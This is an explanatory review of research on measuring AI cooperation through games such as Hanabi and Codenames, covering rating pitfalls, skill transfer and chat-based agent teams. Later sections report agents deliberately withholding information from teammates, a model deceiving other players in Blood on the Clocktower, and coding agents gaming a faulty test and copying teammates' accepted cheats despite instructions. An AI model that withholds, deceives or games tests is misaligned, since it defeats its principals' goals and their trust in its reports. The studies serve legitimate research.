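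*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking that avoids mixed teams. Google DeepMind and Kaggle ran 147,015 matches between 39 models across ten games. One is a word-association game based on Codenames, in which two copies of one model play against two copies of another. In these results, the most recent for a game of this kind, Gemini 4 Carbon came first with a rating of 706, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 597 and GPT-5.5 with 533. The weakest model's rating is set at 0. Carbon's 109-point lead means it should beat Argon about 65% of the time.

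These are self-play ratings, so they don't show how Carbon would do with another partner.

### One game counted as four

The same project shows how easily team games can distort the statistics. To save money, a scheduling program arranges fewer games between two models once there is strong enough evidence that one is better. The program counted a separate result for each pair of opposing players, so it recorded each game between two teams of two as four identical results.

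Four copies of a result contain no more information than one, but a calculation that treats them as separate games roughly halves the estimated error. Suppose the gap between two models is 1.5 times its standard error, which gives 93% confidence that they are in the right order. Halving the estimated error makes the gap three standard errors and raises the confidence to 99.9%. Under the program's formula, the target then drops from 20 games for each seating order to one.

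Plomecka and colleagues estimated the effect of this error by simulating the word-association game. Among pairs whose order the program rated at least 95% certain, 1.68% were in the wrong order when each game was counted four times, compared with 0.26% when each was counted once. The error therefore made false confidence about six times as common, though still rare. The public ranking counts each game once, so the error reduced the amount of evidence behind the ranking but did not give team games extra weight.

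A rating also depends on the other players in the pool. On the competition's open ladder, some agents raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baseline agents that were always available. The organisers later released a fixed set of reference agents to play against newcomers. In Codenames, a new agent plays 36 games, nine in each of the four seats, and rotates through three partners. Only the newcomer's rating changes, so newcomers can't affect one another's scores.

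Even with this design, a win rate over 36 games is uncertain by about 16 percentage points, and the win rate for a single seat by about 33. The Codenames reference agents (In2AI, STARS and RLGaming) will also sometimes end a game by giving an illegal clue, whether as the newcomer's partner or rival.

### Playing from a guide

Hanabi appeared in 2010, and players have written a great deal about its strategy. A language model may have learned from this writing that players should hint at 1s early and protect their 5s. Ramesh and colleagues argue that because reasoning models play reasonably well even with the simplest prompt, they are not simply reciting solutions to specific situations. This is a reasonable argument against memorised deals, since a shuffled deck hardly ever repeats, but the models could still be using memorised advice that is useful in every deal.

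A player can follow a guide's advice without considering what a particular partner knows or means, although people learn from guides too and following good advice takes some skill. Researchers also cannot assume that a model will use whatever advice it has read, since DeepSeek-R1 did better with the human stand-ins in two-player games when its prompt described their conventions.

Reversing the numbers on the cards is a simple way to test for memorised advice. The stacks would run from 5 down to 1, and each colour would have three 5s and a single 1. Only the labels would change, so a player who reasons from the rules should score about as well as before. A player who relies on a guide would protect the 5s, now the most common cards, and might throw away the only 1 of a colour. If the score dropped sharply, the researchers would still have to check that the model had understood the new rules.

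Another option is to use a game that no guide covers. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) tests agents on 20 unfamiliar games, giving them ten attempts at each of the five hardest and five at each of the others. It measures an agent's best performance separately from its improvement between the first and last attempts. In a cooperative game, the same approach could separate what partners knew at the start from what they learned by playing together.

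### Confounds and controls

| What can distort the score | Control |
|---|---|
| Another player's illegal move ends the game | Report these games separately and state who made the error |
| A program replaces or rejects unreadable moves | Publish the rule and count how often it applies |
| A few easy or difficult deals | Give every agent the same deals, use many of them and swap seats |
| The wording of the prompt | Repeat the test with other prompts |
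| Lost games keep their points or count as 0 | Report how many games were lost and give both averages |
| The players would have succeeded without the messages | Swap the messages with those from another game |
| Talking gives the players more time to think | Give a single player the same number of chances to review its plan |
| Weak play unrelated to communication | Let the players see the hidden information |
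| An especially good or badly matched partner | Rotate partners and publish the score of every pair |
| One team result counted several times | Use the whole game as the unit of analysis |
| Memorised strategy advice | Relabel the cards or use an unfamiliar game |

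## Does skill in these games carry over to other cooperation?

One way to find out is to train a model on a game and see what else it gets better at. Ramesh and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model with 4 billion parameters, using about 6,000 examples from Hanabi games played by o3. Each example included a rating from −1 to 1 for every legal move, and the training rewarded the model for choosing highly rated moves.

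The model's average Hanabi score rose from about 5 points to 12 when the prompt included the game engine's deductions, and from under 2 to about 8 when the model kept its own notes. Ramesh and colleagues then gave it four tests it had not trained on.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Group guessing game, first run of 200 games | 61.0% | 73.0% |
| Group guessing game, second run of 200 games | 60.5% | 71.5% |
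| EventQA, questions about events in a text of 64,000 tokens | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| EventQA, 128,000 tokens | 62.6% | 66.8% |
| EventQA, 800,000 tokens | 37.2% | 43.6% |
| IFBench, following instructions | 30.9% | 31.5% |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 48.7% | 50.0% |

The guessing game is the only one of the four that involves a team. Ten copies of the model each propose a whole number, and they win if the numbers add up to a hidden target within 50 rounds. No copy sees the others' guesses or knows how many players there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Over the two runs combined, wins rose from 243 to 289 out of 400, too large a change to be explained by luck in the games. But both runs used the same trained model, so they don't show whether repeating the training would have the same effect.

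### Which ability transferred?

The guessers exchange no messages, so the training cannot have helped them give or interpret hints. Their difficulty is that they all react to the same feedback. Suppose the target is 247 and all ten players guess 25, for a total of 250. If they all respond to "too high" by guessing 24, the total drops to 240, and if they all respond to "too low" by going back to 25, they can repeat this forever. They can't reach 247 while they all give the same number, because the total is then a multiple of ten. Three players could instead guess 24 while the other seven stay at 25.

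A player could help by realising that the others are adjusting too, and changing its guess less often. But it could also do better just by remembering its earlier guesses, adjusting its guess in small steps and answering in the right format. Hanabi training could have improved any of these habits. Copies of a model don't always give the same answer to the same prompt, so differences between players can arise by chance.

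The other tests only weakly favour the simpler explanations. The gains on EventQA suggest that the model became better at keeping track of events, which it had to do when it kept its own Hanabi notes. However, a search program picked out passages for the model, so it did not have to hold the whole text in memory. The improvement on IFBench is within the margin of error, and the one in mathematics may well be too.

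Better results after Hanabi training don't by themselves show that a model learned something about partners, because competitive games can also improve reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) reports such gains from games in which one player's win is the other's loss, and *Stratagem* (2026) found that training on several games improved performance in competition mathematics. A useful control would be to train the same model in the same way on a game without a partner.

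*MARSHAL* (2025) trained a Qwen model on tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a small version of Hanabi, then had it work with other agents in one cooperative system and one competitive system. These teams answered mathematics and general questions, so a better team score could come from better individual reasoning rather than better cooperation.

### When agents can talk freely

Agents that work together outside these games can usually write to one another as much as they like. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of teamwork in an online role-playing game with teams of 3 to 20 agents. In one task, miners dig up ore and coal, a smelter turns them into iron bars, and smiths forge swords and an axe. Each agent has its own skills, equipment and starting place and cannot see what the others see, so the team has to coordinate by chat. Teams have 25 to 55 rounds,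 depending on the task.

Google's Gemini 3 Flash completed 52% of the 100 main tasks, compared with 45% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36% for GPT-5 Mini and 20% for DeepSeek R1-70B. None of these was a leading model by late 2026, so 52% is not the limit of what AI teams can do.

Chat made a large difference. Without it, Gemini completed only 22.9% of tasks, and a single agent with all the roles and equipment completed 28.6%. Agents given a plan written by people, but no chat, completed 17.6%, perhaps because they could not repair the plan when something went wrong. When one agent could read every message and direct the team, the figure was 60%. The ordinary team completed 54.3% of a smaller set of 35 tasks, and most of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 35. If the researchers used that set throughout, chat added 11 completed tasks and the coordinator only two more.

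A completed task doesn't show how well the agents worked together. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *TeamBench*, point out that a team's pass rate can hide the fact that one agent did another's job. Shu and colleagues therefore also calculated what share of a team's actions contributed to its success:

1. Find the action or actions that directly achieved the goal.
2. Go back one round at a time and ask a language model which earlier actions made those possible. Add these to the list, then look for the actions that made them possible in turn.
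3. Divide the number of actions on the list by the number of actions that all the agents took.

In one task, for example, a lumberjack had to supply logs so that others could make a staff for a wizard. Twelve of the team's 27 actions contributed, so the team scored 44%. A failed task scores 0.

Gemini averaged 0.320, and Shu and colleagues concluded that less than a third of its actions contributed to success. This understates the team's efficiency because the average includes failed tasks, which score zero. In the 52% of tasks that Gemini completed, about 61% of actions contributed (0.52 × 0.61 ≈ 0.32). The measure also counts useful actions that didn't help a teammate, so agents working separately on different parts of a task could score well.

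The agents' mistakes in AgentWorld suggest where skill at Hanabi might help. Of 61 communication errors in Gemini's games, 23 were out-of-date or redundant messages, such as asking for news of some sticks when the wizard had already made the staff. In another ten, an agent confused the roles, for instance by asking the wrong teammate for coal. Language models playing Hanabi also lost track of what their teammates knew, so an agent that got better at tracking this in one setting might do better in the other. Working out the hidden meaning of a hint should matter less in AgentWorld, because an agent that doesn't understand can ask.

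### When does talking help?

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that shared their findings with the same number of agents working alone. Both groups played ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must discover. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a group succeeded if any member completed the game.

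Three communicating agents solved 4.6% of games, about as many as 13 independent ones. Five solved 8%, about as many as 33 independent ones. These ratios come from only four of the 25 games, because the teams of five never solved the others. On one of the four, the teams of five succeeded in 65% of attempts, while single agents failed in all 64 of theirs. The low overall rates reflect the model Park and colleagues chose. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 99.9% with one scaffold, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

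Sharing helps when a task has several stages and different agents make progress on each. Suppose agent A would need one hour for the first stage and five for the second, while agent B would need four and two. Working separately, each takes six hours. If A passes its result to B after one hour, B can finish two hours later, so the team needs only three hours. In general, if agent i needs time Xᵢⱼ for stage j,

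time for a team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

time for independent agents = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

In this model the team never takes longer, but the model assumes that sharing uses no resources and that agents can recognise a result worth building on. Park and colleagues found that talking did not help when these assumptions failed. Five agents splitting one agent's budget of moves did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computer tasks that often give no reliable sign of partial progress, two communicating agents succeeded 60.7% of the time. Two independent attempts succeeded 62.4% of the time, but they counted as a success if either was right, whereas the team had only one final answer.

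More messages can make a team perform worse. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), messaging did not improve the scores of teams built from the two stronger models, and it lowered the scores of teams built from the weakest model by 4.4 to 7.1 points. Most messages were progress reports to a lead agent that already received each worker's results.

These teams need to decide what is worth sharing, check what others share and build on it. Hanabi partly tests the first ability because hints are scarce, but its hints are always true, so players never have to check them. A model could therefore be good at Hanabi and mediocre at working in these teams, or the reverse.

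### Do game scores predict how well teams work?

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of models' scores in Hanabi, Codenames or similar games with their results in tasks like these. Research on such tasks is quite new. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) note a lack of studies of how agents collaborate without a fixed communication protocol.

The closest evidence comes from economic games. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six such games. The same models then worked in teams that analysed data and wrote scientific reports on a shared budget.

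In one game, each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives

payoff = 2 × (lowest effort in the group) − (own effort)

Each player gets 10 if everyone chooses an effort of 10, but if one player chooses 0, the players who chose 10 each get −10. Models that chose higher efforts later wrote more accurate reports, and the games as a group predicted the teams' results even after the researchers controlled for general ability. The team tasks typically took 67 times as long to run as the games.

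This shows that a simple game can predict more realistic teamwork. But players in the effort game must decide whether to risk a loss by relying on others, a choice that Hanabi and Codenames players don't face, so the result may not apply to those games. The models tested also had at most 70 billion parameters, and larger models may show a different pattern.

### Able to cooperate, but not inclined to

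Cooperation requires both the ability to help others and the willingness to do so. In a game like Hanabi, all players receive the same payoff, so a competent player who wants a high score will want to help the others. Such a game therefore measures mainly ability.

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate the two. Ten agents, all copies of one model, held different information and needed one another's to complete tasks. They could request and send information without limit or penalty, and a public list showed who held what. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, but the revenue from a task went to the agent that submitted it, so an agent gained nothing for itself by answering a request.

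The researchers then had a program take over either the requesting or the sending. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of those completed by a program that did everything.

| Model | Agents do everything | Program makes the requests | Program sends the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
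| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when a program sent the information, so it could request what it needed and submit its tasks. When o3 had to answer requests itself, its teams completed very little, even though it was one of the best language models at Hanabi in the tests by Ramesh and colleagues. Yadav and colleagues conclude that models like o3 withheld information, and they report that the agents' private reasoning often described this as a deliberate strategy.

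The results for o3-mini make that explanation less certain. In the ordinary version, it answered about 95% of requests and so showed little sign of unwillingness. Its score fell only when the program began asking every holder for every missing piece. The extra requests may have confused the agents or changed how they treated requests, so some of the apparent withholding could be a failure of ability. The evidence of unwillingness is stronger for the o3 agents, which answered only 60% of requests even without the program.

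### What a common payoff leaves out

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) divides the abilities needed for cooperation into four groups. Hanabi, Codenames and other games in which teammates share a payoff test some of these abilities much better than others.

| Part of cooperation | What it includes | What the games test |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Predicting what others will do, and working out their beliefs and preferences | Behaviour and beliefs; the players already know that their teammates want to win |
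| Communication | Finding common ground, coping with a limited channel, teaching, and judging whether a message is honest | Common ground and limited channels; teammates have no reason to lie |
| Commitment | Making promises and threats that others can rely on | Almost nothing, because no player gains by breaking a promise to the team |
| Institutions | Conventions, social norms, formal rules and systems of trust | Conventions, but not rules that restrain selfish behaviour |

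The prisoner's dilemma shows why commitment is a separate problem. In the version that Dafoe and colleagues use, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Even players who understand each other perfectly and talk for hours may both defect. If one player could make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other did, the other would do best to cooperate.

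Players who share a common payoff don't face this temptation and have no reason to leave the work to others. Dafoe and colleagues cite Hanabi as a game of pure common interest and argue that researchers also need to study mixed motives, where problems of trust, deception and commitment arise. High scores in Hanabi are therefore no evidence that an agent would keep a promise once it became inconvenient.

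### Teamwork for any goal

Players on one team may share a payoff while working against everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues warn that groups can use skill at cooperation to exclude others or collude.

In Blood on the Clocktower, a small evil team knows who its members are and tries to hide among the good players, who don't know whom to trust. Each day all the players vote on whom to execute, and each night the Demon, who leads the evil team, secretly kills a player. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports 386 games in which copies of one model played the good team and copies of another played the evil team. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was rated about 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6 from February, so it should win about 92% of games between them.

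In one game, the Demon, played by GPT-6 Astra, pretended to be an Investigator, a good character who can identify possible evil players. An evil teammate privately suggested that the Demon accuse it, because the teammate's power would still help the team after its death. The Demon did so, and the good players executed the teammate. A good player's power then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player, and the evil team won.

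The plan depended on the kind of reasoning that Hanabi and Decrypto are meant to test. The two teammates had to predict what the others would learn and what they would conclude from it. Patel singled out this game as especially impressive, so it shows that a recent model can manage such a plan, but not how often models do.

Agents can also spread bad behaviour without planning it together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to cheat to pass the test and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. Agents on a team could read a record of one another's submissions. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks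 of 256 agents, without such labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Learning from a teammate's work is normally useful, but here it taught agents a forbidden shortcut. Agents working alone also cheated without seeing an example, as 30 out of 68 did when they read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and mostly used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

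Honest agents could use the same channels to prevent cheating. When an unlabeled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After a warning from one honest teammate, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. It had a working example to copy, so it probably could have cheated but was not disposed to.

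### Why a narrow test is still useful

A game without selfish motives can still show whether a player has abilities that cooperation often requires. Communication outside games can also be limited. Dafoe and colleagues mention scuba divers, who rely on a small set of hand signs, and a self-driving car that has to understand a police officer's wave. Skill in clue and hint games seems most likely to carry over to such situations, although none of these studies tested that. A low Hanabi score is weaker evidence of how well a player would cooperate in a team that can chat, since teammates can ask questions and correct misunderstandings.

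Measuring ability separately also helps developers choose a remedy, because a low team score alone doesn't show whether a model has trouble carrying out the work or is withholding information. In the information-sharing experiment by Yadav and colleagues, models that had trouble with the work roughly doubled their performance when given clear instructions to request what they needed, answer requests and submit finished tasks. Models that withheld information responded better to a small bonus for sharing it.
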